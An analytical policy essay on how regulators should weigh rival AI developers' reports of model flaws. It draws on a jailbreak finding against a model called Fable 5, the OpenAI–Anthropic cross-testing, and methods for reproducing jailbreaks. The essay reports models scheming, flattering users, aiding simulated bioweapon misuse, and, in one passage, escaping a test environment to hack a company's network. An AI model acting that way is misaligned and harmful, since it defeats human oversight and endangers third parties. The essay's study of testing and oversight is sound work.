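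Precise claims are more credible than general ones because a developer risks more by making them falsely. Anthropic said that its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anyone with the prompts and access to the model could check that figure, and Anthropic would look very bad if it were wrong. But the figure covers only that technique, so a regulator that believes it still knows little about others.

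Developers sometimes publish an outside review along with their own conclusions. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether Anthropic's deployed models might take harmful actions on their own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. An outside review helps a regulator most if the company would have published it even if it had been unfavorable, which the regulator should not assume. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, October 2026) describes a Reuters finding that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

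### Selective reporting

A company can mislead a regulator without saying anything false, because it chooses which tests to run, which results to show and which other models to compare with its own.

A good test result can become nearly worthless as evidence if a company runs many tests and reports only one. The independent test in the example wrongly signals a severe flaw 5% of the time. If a rival runs 20 different tests of this quality on a model with only a minor flaw, and their errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one false alarm. It can then send the regulator that one result, with full documentation. A severe flaw would almost certainly have produced an alarm too, so the likelihood ratio drops from 18 to about 1.6, hardly better than for the rival's unsupported claim. If the false alarm comes from the test's design, repeating that test won't expose the problem.

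A developer can make a safeguard look stronger by reporting only some of its test results. Suppose a red team tries ten attack methods and one works. The developer can truthfully say that its safeguard defeated nine methods. A regulator needs to know how many methods the team tried and what happened with the tenth.

The models a company chooses to test limit what its results can show. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers compared three Claude models, which could not show whether other companies' products would have done the same work. Amazon's safety framework has little about such comparisons. Its threshold for cyberattacks concerns how much a model helps attackers beyond what published research and current tools already offer. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that those tools could include competitors' models. Amazon may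 have made other comparisons that it left out of the paper.

Anthropic supplied the missing comparison itself and chose the models. Its choice of models is less of a problem than it might seem, because a single other model with the same ability is enough to show that the ability isn't unique to Fable 5, even if Anthropic left out models that failed. Giving the other models more help could undermine the comparison, however. If Anthropic's staff gave a small model dozens of attempts and pointed it to the right file, while Fable 5 had found the flaw in one attempt, the two results would not be equivalent.

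Regulators can limit selective reporting by asking a company for a complete list of the tests it ran, including the models, settings and number of attempts. A company that must certify this list cannot omit a bad result without leaving a visible gap or making a false statement. Without the list, the regulator cannot tell whether a result was withheld or the test was never run. Economists have shown that how much an interested party reveals depends heavily on whether others can tell the difference.

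### Economic models of interested advisers

Two papers from 1981 explain why silence can reveal bad news. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* deals with a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer. Milgrom describes a "persuasion game", in which an interested party tries to influence a decision by choosing which data to provide. His examples include a regulated firm and its regulator.

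Suppose five developers have classifiers that block 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of attacks in a standard test. The regulator knows these five scores but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes a result, the regulator assumes the average of 70% for everyone, so the developer at 90% gains by publishing. The average for the silent developers then falls to 65%, so the developer at 80% publishes as well. The average falls to 60% and then 55% as the developers at 70% and 60% publish for the same reason. Only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing, and the regulator can infer its score from its silence.

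In Milgrom's version, the regulator responds to withheld data with "extreme skepticism", assuming that the missing information is very unfavorable. The interested party's best response is then to disclose everything. This result depends on three assumptions. First, the party can hide data but cannot falsify it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. Second, communication costs nothing. Third, the regulator can detect that something is missing.

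AI companies' reports often fail to meet these conditions. A regulator may not know which tests a company ran, and companies can have legitimate reasons to withhold results. Publishing a working jailbreak can help attackers, for example, and test details may contain trade secrets. Because careful companies sometimes withhold results too, the regulator cannot treat silence as an admission. Milgrom also considers a game in which the interested party reports what helps its case and withholds what doesn't, which is closer to the usual situation in AI.

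Some statements cannot be verified, such as an executive's remark that a rival's model worries him. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed such statements in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an adviser who knows the facts can say anything without penalty, and the listener knows how far their interests differ. They show that the adviser can convey only rough categories, which become rougher the more their interests differ.

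Their standard example can be applied to a rival that reports a flaw to a regulator. Suppose the flaw's severity is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The regulator wants its response to match the severity exactly, and the rival wants the response to be 0.1 higher. The rival can then credibly convey only whether the severity is below or above 0.3. The regulator responds to "low" with 0.15, the midpoint of the lower range, and to "high" with 0.65. A rival that has found a flaw of exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to exaggerate. If the regulator took finer gradations at face value, the rival would have reason to exaggerate. The rival therefore gives flaws of 0.35 and 0.95 the same description. If it wants a response that is 0.25 or more above the right one, its report conveys no information about severity.

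A conversation between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary is mostly talk that the government can't check, unless test results come with it. In the Fable 5 case there was a written report, which brought Amazon's claim closer to Milgrom's model, where the regulator can check what a company chooses to show.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask whether competition between such parties brings out all the relevant facts, assuming the information they provide is verifiable. One interested party may be enough if the decision-maker is well informed about the issues and about what that party wants, and draws the right conclusions from silence. If the decision-maker is naive or badly informed, even competition between parties is generally not enough.

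Parties with sufficiently opposed interests are an important exception. Even a regulator that believes whatever evidence it sees and never wonders what is missing can reach the right decision if, whenever it is about to make a mistake, some party wants to correct the mistake and has the evidence to do so. For example, a rival would produce a test that the developer left out, and the developer would respond with any comparison missing from the rival's report. This is the best theoretical support for listening to competitors, but it requires each side to have the relevant evidence and know what the other has said.

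In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider how to motivate people to look for evidence. Suppose a regulator hires one investigator to search for evidence both that a model is dangerous and that it is safe, and can reward the investigator only according to the final decision. If the investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the two may cancel out and leave the decision unchanged, so the investigator earns no more than a lazy one who found nothing. Two advocates, each rewarded when their own side wins, have a clear reason to work hard.

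A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, extends the analysis to contracts that also depend on the information provided, and finds that partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial agents. Rivals and developers cost a regulator even less, because they pay for their own research. But the developer has far more access to its model than the rival does, and a regulator that hears both may side with the developer for that reason alone.

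### The case for listening to rivals

Competitors have advantages in checking a developer's claims. They employ people who build and attack similar systems every day, and they have comparable models to use as a baseline. They also have a strong motive to find flaws that the developer has missed or would prefer to ignore. A neutral body with a small budget may never look where those flaws are.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, is the most prominent advocate of having competitors check each other's models. In July 2026 he proposed that leading AI companies get a week or two of early access to each other's new models. "Competitors can keep each other honest," he told *The Economist*, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. He argued that officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge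 whether a model should be released. Under his plan, the government would step in only if a company had flagged a security issue and the developer was not working to fix it.

Musk's argument about expertise is sound, though some governments have built up their own technical staff. His plan would also benefit him by giving xAI an early look at competitors' products and keeping regulators at a distance. As with the warnings about open-weight models, that benefit is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but not to reject it.

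Rivals also have a reputation to protect. *A Theory of Advocates* models a biased adviser who repeatedly advises the same planner. Each time, the planner learns how accurate the advice was, which reduces the adviser's incentive to distort it. An AI company that expects to deal with the same officials for years has a similar reason not to exaggerate. But this works only if the officials later find out whether the company was right. If nobody checks a warning, or if the government never discloses what it found, a company that exaggerates loses nothing. A company might also accept some damage to its reputation to take a competitor's most important product off the market for a few weeks.

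Even honest and capable companies are poor judges of each other's safeguards. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization in London, explain why. Companies keep some safeguards secret for competitive or security reasons, and outsiders who observe a model's behavior may not see all the protections around it. Different methods can also achieve equivalent results, so a rival may mistake an unfamiliar safeguard for a weak one. Companies also appear to lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model's abilities definitively required the stronger protections it had applied.

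Williams and colleagues add that companies may overestimate their own safeguards and underestimate their competitors', and that commercial pressure can make this worse. They support this mostly by reasoning about incentives and don't measure how often companies get it wrong. They also report that at least six of the 13 organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to the risk of their models relative to competitors'. OpenAI's framework allowed it to reduce its own safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's had a similar provision. Such a policy can give a company two incentives to conclude that a rival's safeguards are weak, because the regulator may restrict the rival and the company may feel free to relax its own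 precautions.

Not knowing a developer's internal safeguards matters less for some findings than for others. A competitor that has obtained a working exploit from a public product can show the prompts and the output, which are evidence of the exploit regardless of what the competitor knows about the safeguards. But it is in a poor position to say that the safeguards as a whole are inadequate.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

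In the best-known test of rivals as evaluators, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in the summer of 2025 to run their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models, and both published the results. One aim was to find blind spots in each company's own testing. OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba said in an interview for *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) that such collaboration is increasingly important.

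OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 against its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The results did not consistently favor either company. The Claude models were best at following an operator's standing instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, slightly ahead of o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On factual questions, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

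Anthropic's results were also mixed. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini often looked more concerning than either Claude model tested. Those three models would help simulated users with serious misuse, including attacks with biological weapons. Both companies' models sometimes flattered users and endorsed their harmful decisions.

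Both companies thus published findings that made a competitor look better than themselves. Such findings are more credible than ones that make a competitor look worse, because they go against the publisher's interest, as an investor's warning about its own investment does. But at least one of these findings has a technical explanation. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions used conversations human attackers had developed against OpenAI's own models. The company replayed them unchanged on Claude, which could have had other weaknesses that these conversations did not test. OpenAI said Claude's strong result was therefore to be expected and warned against "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

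A company's report can also make a competitor's models look weaker than they are. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models at first appeared weaker than o3, but they turned out to be about equal once OpenAI had accounted for mistakes by the automated grader, a program that scores the answers. If a hostile competitor had sent the raw scores to a regulator, they would have been misleading even though they came from a real test. In another jailbreak scenario, Claude resisted better with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, so a tester could have made it look stronger or weaker by choosing that setting.

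The exercise also had gaps in coverage. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run. The results therefore describe the models more than the products the public was using. Anthropic left out o3-pro because it didn't work with Anthropic's preferred testing tools. GPT-5 was not part of the exchange either, but OpenAI had launched it by the time it published its report on the joint testing. That report included OpenAI's own claim that GPT-5 had substantially improved in several of the areas tested.

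Cooperation made the exchange more informative than a typical warning from a competitor. Each company knew the other would publish, and each could read the results and reply. Neither was asking a regulator to restrict the other's models. The exchange is therefore good evidence that rivals can test each other competently and fairly when little is at stake, but weaker evidence of how they would act if a competitor's launch depended on the results. OpenAI wrote that independent bodies like CAISI and AISI are particularly valuable for standardizing such tests.

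### The agreement that fell through

The companies later tried to formalize the arrangement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that they had nearly reached an agreement. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding contract earlier in the year for a series of tests to find flaws and possible dangers. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

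Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned the deal, for reasons that are not public. His account is secondhand and written for investors, but he identifies several plausible obstacles. A company that lets a rival probe its model reveals where the model is weak. The rival could also use the answers to train a cheaper imitation (distillation), which the promise not to keep data may have been meant to prevent.

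Liability may have been an even greater deterrent. If a company releases a model after a competitor has warned it in writing, anyone harmed by the model can use the warning in court. Musk said that the liability "would be enormous". This would make developers take warnings seriously, which is good when the warnings are right. It would also give competitors an easy way to create legal trouble for each other, because even an exaggerated warning leaves a written record. Ehsan concludes that voluntary agreements are unstable, because a company can avoid the record by staying out, and that a rule for all companies would remove this advantage.

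The idea still has prominent supporters. ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Musk repeated his call for developers to test each other's models. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called it "the smartest safety idea in months". But the companies would have to do much more than they have so far. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, shares information about vulnerabilities and threats. Its members do not share unreleased models with one another, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, and xAI is not a member. Under the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed, a warning would still have come after the public had access to the model, as Amazon's did.

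### When competing accounts bring out the truth

Competition between companies helps a regulator most when each side can see the other's evidence and has time to answer it, and when the regulator can check the points they disagree on. It also helps if the companies have opposing interests. OpenAI and Anthropic are on the same side on open-weight models, so a regulator that consulted only those two would miss the case for openness. Ehsan warns that two dominant companies could certify each other, which would make it harder for newcomers to enter the market and do little to make anyone safer.

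Keeping the evidence secret removes most of the benefit of letting a developer respond. A developer that doesn't know the exact prompts cannot show that an older model gives the same answers, or that the tester used an unusual setting. Anthropic had a copy of what it believed was the report behind the government's order, but it had no comparable opportunity to answer the other companies that called officials.

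A right of reply is of little use without enough time to exercise it. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes on June 12. Amodei could have described a comparison with other models in that time, but the officials could hardly have examined one. Anthropic published its comparison 18 days later.

Even with open evidence and a full reply, a regulator that cannot run a test has to choose between two experts who contradict each other. It may then side with whichever company seems more trustworthy or cooperative. Several officials who defended the Fable 5 order talked mainly about Anthropic's attitude. Such a technical dispute is often easy to settle, though, because a competitor's report that is weak as testimony can still explain how to test its claims. If it gives the exact prompts, the model version and the expected output, a competent tester can run the test the same day.

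## What a regulator can do before a finding is verified

When a company reports a dangerous flaw in a model, the regulator has to decide what to do before anyone has finished testing the claim. Leaving the model available lets attackers exploit the flaw if it is real, while banning the model hurts users needlessly if the report is exaggerated. Regulators have several options between these extremes, and the best one depends on how likely the flaw is to be severe, how much damage it could do and the drawbacks of each measure.

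### Five interim measures

The mildest measure is to request data. The regulator can ask the reporting company for its prompts, settings and full results, and the developer for usage records that show whether anyone has already tried the technique. Requesting data protects nobody directly, but it takes little effort and can accompany any of the stronger measures.

A regulator can also warn those at risk, such as hospitals or the maintainers of a widely used program. Warnings work well when the recipients can protect themselves, for example by installing a patch. They help much less if a model can find unknown flaws, because the recipients don't know what to repair. A public warning also shows attackers where to look, so the regulator may prefer to warn a small group privately.

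The third measure is to block one function, where the developer refuses a certain kind of request, or passes it to a weaker model, and leaves everything else running. Anthropic's eventual fix for Fable 5 worked this way. A temporary block can be cruder than a permanent one, since users will put up with more false positives for three days than for a year. However, attackers may find a wording that gets past the block.

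Limiting access to vetted users is a stronger measure. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to his letter to Anthropic, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). An annex listed the organizations. Such limits keep a model available to many defenders, but they shut out small companies and independent researchers, and they fail if the vetting is poor.

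The last measure is to suspend the model. This stops all use that goes through the developer, both harmful and legitimate, but does not affect other models with the same ability.

A measure can have a broader effect than its wording suggests, as when the June 12 ban on foreign users became a suspension for everyone. A regulator therefore needs to ask the developer which restrictions it can carry out. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) warned that controls on model weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the model. The June 12 order raised the same problem because it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A suspension should at least exempt the people who are repairing and testing the model.

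### A decision example

Suppose a severe flaw causes the public 100 units of harm for each day it stays open, and a minor flaw causes none. Suspending the model prevents all of the flaw's harm but causes 20 units of harm a day through lost use. A narrow block prevents 70% of the flaw's harm and causes 4 units a day through lost use. These figures are invented, like the probabilities in the earlier example of a rival's report.

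If *p* is the chance that the flaw is severe, the expected daily loss is 100*p* from leaving the model open, 4 + 30*p* from the narrow block, and 20 from suspension.

| What the regulator knows | Chance of a severe flaw | Leave open | Narrow block | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival reported it, but a reproduction failed | 2% | **2** | 4.6 | 20 |
| A rival reported it | 14% | 14 | **8.2** | 20 |
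| An independent tester reproduced it, without any report from a rival | 67% | 67 | 24.1 | **20** |

The narrow block is the best choice when the probability that the finding is correct is between about 6% and 53%. Below that range the regulator should leave the model open, and above it the regulator should suspend the model. If no narrow block is available, suspension is justified only above 20%. A rival's report alone doesn't put the probability that high, so a regulator with no other evidence should then leave the model open while it investigates.

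Testing helps here because its result can change which measure is best. Suppose the measures would last 18 days, as the Fable 5 controls did. Over that period, suspending the model would mean a public loss of 360 units, and keeping the narrow block would mean a loss of about 148. The regulator could instead use the narrow block for one day while the independent tester from the earlier example tries to reproduce the flaw, then suspend the model if the tester succeeds and reopen it if the tester fails. After a rival's report, the tester would succeed about 17% of the time, and a success would put the chance of a severe flaw at 75%, because the report also counts as evidence. The average loss under this plan would be about 90 units: 8 from the first day, 57 from suspending the model after a success and 24 from severe flaws that the test missed. That is almost 60 units less than the loss from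 keeping the narrow block for all 18 days.

The best choice depends partly on how much harm the block prevents and how much suspension costs. If the block prevented only 30% of the harm, it would cost 13.8 units a day at a 14% chance, hardly better than doing nothing. The regulator will often get its estimate of the block's effectiveness from the developer, who wants to keep the model on the market. If suspension cost more than 34 units a day, the original block would be the better choice even if the flaw were certainly severe.

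The cost of a suspension is also hard to estimate. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that Legion, a legal technology startup, sued the government over the June 12 order and said each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. A company seeking relief in court has reason to describe its losses in strong terms, but other costs would fall on customers who never sue. In *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh advises companies to consider spreading their work across several models in case one becomes unavailable, though he says this could be costly and inefficient.

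### When the harm may be irreversible

Harm often continues after the model closes, although the example assumes it stops then. An intruder who gets into a power company's network on Monday may still be there on Friday, and nobody can make stolen medical records secret again. In these cases, the regulator has to count all the later damage that results from each day of exposure.

Suppose each day of exposure to a severe flaw causes 100 units of damage a day for ten days, or 1,000 units in total. With a 14% chance of a severe flaw, the expected loss per day is 140 units if the model stays open, 46 under the narrow block, and still 20 under suspension. The regulator should now suspend the model on the rival's word alone. Suspension is the best choice at any probability above about 5%.

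Verification can still change the regulator's decision in this version. If the reproduction fails and the chance drops to 2%, the narrow block has an expected loss of 10 units a day, half that of suspension, so the regulator should replace the suspension with the narrow block.

Officials can misuse the argument from irreversible harm, because a large enough imagined disaster would justify suspending any model over any rumor. One safeguard is to count only the harm that the suspension would prevent. If attackers could do 90% of the damage with other models, suspending this one prevents only 100 of the 1,000 units of harm. The narrow block is then the best choice again at 14%. This is why it mattered whether other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report.

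Suspensions can also do lasting damage, because a customer that has rebuilt its systems around another model may not come back when the suspension ends. In an August letter to the administration, five senators argued that customers and allies who cannot predict whether they will keep access to American models may switch to Chinese ones (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They noted that the stock price of a Chinese AI company under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June 12 order, though the timing alone does not show that the order was the cause.

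### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department could act against Fable 5 within a day because it used a power that lets it skip most of the usual steps. To send an "is informed" letter like the one Anthropic received, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security must find an "unacceptable risk" that a military intelligence service in China, Russia or another listed country would use the product. The bureau reviews any license application with a "presumption of denial", so a company is unlikely to get quick relief by applying for a license.

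The provision does not require the bureau to show its evidence, hear the company first or set an end date. The US Code also exempts export-control decisions from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally makes agencies consult the public on new rules and lets courts review their decisions. A separate section calls for public comment when the government identifies an emerging technology to control, but it also allows "interim controls", including telling a person that a license is required.

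Acting this quickly makes sense for physical goods. As Rozenshtein notes, the government had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A buyer who learned of a rule months ahead could stockpile the chips. Nobody can stockpile access to a model that runs on the developer's servers in the same way, although a competitor could collect many of the model's answers to train an imitation.

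Commerce's letter was poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in Harvard Law Review, calls it odd that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but restricted foreign nationals from every country. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, News Times reports, so Anthropic would have taken a serious risk by keeping the model available while it disputed the order's scope.

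These letters can also influence companies that never receive one. According to S&P Global, bureau head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they do not follow the officially voluntary path in the June executive order.

### What fair procedure adds to accuracy

Fair procedure helps the government avoid mistakes, though people usually defend it as something the government owes a company. Another dispute involving Anthropic shows this. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's main stated fear was that Anthropic could switch off or alter its model during a military operation. Anthropic saw this reasoning only after it sued. It then explained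 that it cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not dispute this.

Lin found that the Pentagon had relied on a "core misunderstanding" that Anthropic "could have readily dispelled" if anyone had asked. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling, which did not concern Fable 5. Whatever happens on appeal, the technical error shows what officials can miss when they don't consult the developer.

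To avoid such errors, a regulator should describe the suspected problem to the developer before acting, or immediately afterwards in an emergency. The developer can then begin a repair and search its records for signs of attacks. The developer also needs to see the evidence, because it can't check a jailbreak without the exact prompts.

Next, the developer gets a right of reply. Suppose it sees the prompts and tries to show that an older model does the same work. It can do this in 70% of cases where the flaw is minor, but only 5% where the flaw is severe. The regulator's staff rerun the comparison, so they don't have to trust the developer. If the chance of a severe flaw was 14% before the reply, a successful comparison lowers it to about 1%, and the regulator can lift the narrow block. If the developer fails to produce one, the chance rises to 34% and the block stays.

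The regulator should also say what would end the measure. In the Fable 5 case, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, while a senior official attributed the controls to Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns. The first reason would call for tighter control of accounts, and the second perhaps for an apology. Engineers cannot tell from either reason how well a new classifier has to work.

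The criteria must also be possible to meet. Reddie, who studies security policy at Berkeley, argues that nobody can currently build a useful model that is impossible to jailbreak. A developer required to show that no jailbreak exists could never reopen its model, but it could reasonably show that the reported technique, and a set of variants chosen by an independent tester, no longer produce the dangerous result.

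An expiry date on a temporary measure forces the regulator to look at the evidence again. Without one, the measure can continue because no official wants to take responsibility for ending it. The measure should last as long as testing takes, which may be a few days for a simple jailbreak. The regulator could renew it if it explained what it had learned since imposing it. For example, it could extend the measure by two days if a tester needed that long to finish. A failure to reproduce the finding would be a reason to let the measure lapse.

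### The questions from Congress

Members of Congress asked about nearly all of these points after the Fable 5 order. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations and red-team reports supported the order and who had prepared them. They also asked whether publicly available models had the same ability and whether the department had tested those models to the same standard.

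In their seventh question, on fair procedure, they asked whether officials had requested that the developer voluntarily pause, restrict or repair the model, how much time had passed between the first warning and the order, and whether the developer had received the factual basis and a chance to fix the problem. Other questions covered the criteria for lifting the order and who would decide. They requested a response by June 26.

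On August 3, after the controls had ended, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They asked mostly about future cases. They wanted to know how a company could offer technical evidence and appeal, what the deadlines for decisions would be, what standards would apply to emergency action, and what role independent experts would have. They also asked how the administration would distinguish isolated jailbreaks, repairable vulnerabilities and abilities that create unacceptable risk. This distinction would help a regulator choose a measure, since a narrow block may be enough for an isolated jailbreak, while an ability that no safeguard can contain may require suspension.

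The senators pointed out that pressure on developers can be informal. They wrote that OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 on June 26 after discussions with the administration. They therefore asked what legal authority officials rely on to request changes to a model, and how they record those requests. Without a record, nobody can later check whether a request was justified.

Neither letter appears to have received a public written reply. Kessler gave partial answers at the July hearing. Asked about Amazon's contact with the White House, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the bureau's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to CAISI. His answer does not establish whether CAISI tested Amazon's finding before June 12. As for the criteria for lifting the controls, Lutnick's June 30 announcement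 cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He was referring to the risk that the models would reach the wrong users.

On the day of the senators' letter, the administration announced that it had finished its framework for reviewing new models before release. It did not disclose the contents, although Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly reviewed a draft (Fortune, 2026). The framework was still secret on October 6, when Democrats were again pressing for answers (Gold, 2026). Criteria that only some companies have seen give little guidance to their customers or to smaller developers.

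### The case for speed and secrecy

Some emergencies leave no time to exchange evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's network. Rep. Ted Lieu writes in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that the models hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and operated unchecked on the internet for four days. He uses the incident to argue for an emergency shutdown power. He also signed the June 18 letter asking for the evidence behind the Fable 5 order. The two positions are compatible because a break-in already under way is itself strong evidence of danger, while a rival's laboratory result still needs checking.

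Officials also had few procedures to follow in June. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that Commerce acted before the government could have set up the classified testing that the June 2 executive order called for. A regulator without a testing team ready will find it harder to justify waiting for verification, since it may not know how long that will take.

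US law sometimes lets the government act first and hear objections later. For example, it can freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before hearing from the group, because a group with advance warning could move the money. Lin cites this as a genuine emergency. But when the government hasn't shown a specific need for urgency, the precedents she applies require it to give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and accept at least a written reply before it labels an organization a national security risk.

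A jailbreak resembles the asset freeze only in that harm may occur during the delay. Warning the developer privately does not help attackers, because the developer is not the one expected to misuse the model. A narrow block can often reduce the danger for the day or two that a reply takes. If only a suspension is safe enough, the regulator can impose it at once and hear the developer within days. The hearing matters more for export controls, because a company that challenges an "is informed" letter in court cannot use the ordinary grounds for reviewing an agency's decision.

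Classified evidence is a harder problem. If the White House suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos, explaining why could have exposed a source. Officials could still have given Anthropic an unclassified summary of the kind of account that worried them, which the company could have investigated. They may also have been able to share more, since the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Both groups in Congress allowed for secrecy, with the House members offering a classified roundtable and the senators accepting a classified annex.

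Disclosure could also spread the technique. A regulator can reduce this risk by telling the public what kind of harm it fears and giving the prompts only to the developer and the testers, under an agreement to keep them confidential until a fix is ready. Without the prompts, the developer's engineers would have to guess which requests to block, making the problem harder to fix.

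## Reproducing a reported weakness and judging its severity

While a temporary measure limits the danger, testers can check whether the reported weakness is real and how much it would help an attacker. They collect the full record of the original test and repeat the test on the same version of the model, first with the original material and then with new material. Experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the testers compare the results with what other models and tools can do. A finding can fail at any of these steps, and the meaning of a failure depends on the step at which it occurs.

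### The record of the original test

A usable record contains every transcript, including failed attempts, along with the model's settings and the exact versions of the model and its safeguards. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifier before the model returned in July, so anyone who tried Amazon's technique on the public product after that was mostly testing the fix. Reproducing the original finding requires the safeguards from early June, which only Anthropic can supply. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, so the company could evidently still run the old ones after the order.

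The transcripts should identify which model produced each answer. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a careless tester could credit Fable 5 with an answer from Opus 4.8.

The record also needs to show what people did between prompts. According to Luta Security, Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps to turn the models' output into test scripts. If an expert did the difficult part by hand, the scripts partly reflect the expert's skill. Testers can check for this by having someone less experienced follow the written steps, or by giving the expert the same task without the model.

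A company that can't produce such a record may still be right. But the regulator won't be able to interpret a failed reproduction, because the testers may have run a different test.

### Repeating the test on the same version

Testers begin with the plain request that the safeguard should block. If the model answers it, the safeguard has a gap and no jailbreak was needed. If the model refuses, the testers try the reported technique with the original prompts and material.

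The number of attempts independent checkers need depends on how often the technique worked for the company. If it works 10% of the time, ten attempts will all fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so ten failures are weak evidence against the finding. Thirty attempts would all fail only about 4% of the time. If the company had reported an 80% success rate, ten failures in ten attempts would be almost impossible unless something had changed between the two tests.

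The testers should look for that change before they reject the finding. The developer may have updated a classifier, or the company may have left a human step out of its record. If they find no such difference, the original result was probably luck or a mistake. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Amazon's finding because its success rate isn't public.

A technique with a low success rate can still be harmful. If it works 10% of the time, an attacker needs ten attempts on average, which a script can make in minutes. But repeated attempts give the developer a better chance of noticing the attacker and closing the account.

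### Trying new material

The catalogued flaws and the planted ones in Amazon's test both have drawbacks. A catalogued flaw may have been described in a model's training data, in which case the model is recalling it rather than finding it. Planted flaws avoid this problem, but the people who plant them may choose textbook mistakes that are easier to spot than those programmers make by accident.

Testers can avoid both drawbacks by using flaws that programmers introduced by accident and that nobody had published when the model's training ended. They should include some code with no known flaws to see how often the model raises a false alarm, and vary the type of flaw and the wording of the request. This protects them from copying an error in the original test, such as a faulty scoring script.

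If the technique works on the old material but not on the new, the finding is real but narrow. If it works only on catalogued flaws, the model may be giving attackers little beyond what the catalogue already contains. If it works on only one type of flaw, the developer can probably block it without disrupting much other work.

### Grading the answers blind

Graders have to judge whether the answers would help an attacker. They may overrate an answer if they know it came from a model famous for its hacking skills, and the developer's own staff may underrate it. The testers therefore remove the names and mix in answers from other models, which they have to collect before grading starts, even though they compare the scores only afterwards.

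Testers can judge an answer better by asking specific questions than by relying on an overall impression. *JADES* (2025) describes an automated method in which several AI agents break a harmful question into sub-questions, check whether the answer addresses each one, and derive a total score. The method imitates how examiners mark an exam, so a panel of experts can also use it by hand. For a software flaw, the panel might ask whether the answer identifies the right flaw and explains its cause correctly, and how much skilled work an attacker would still have to do. If the answer contains code, the testers can run it on an isolated copy of the program instead of relying on opinion.

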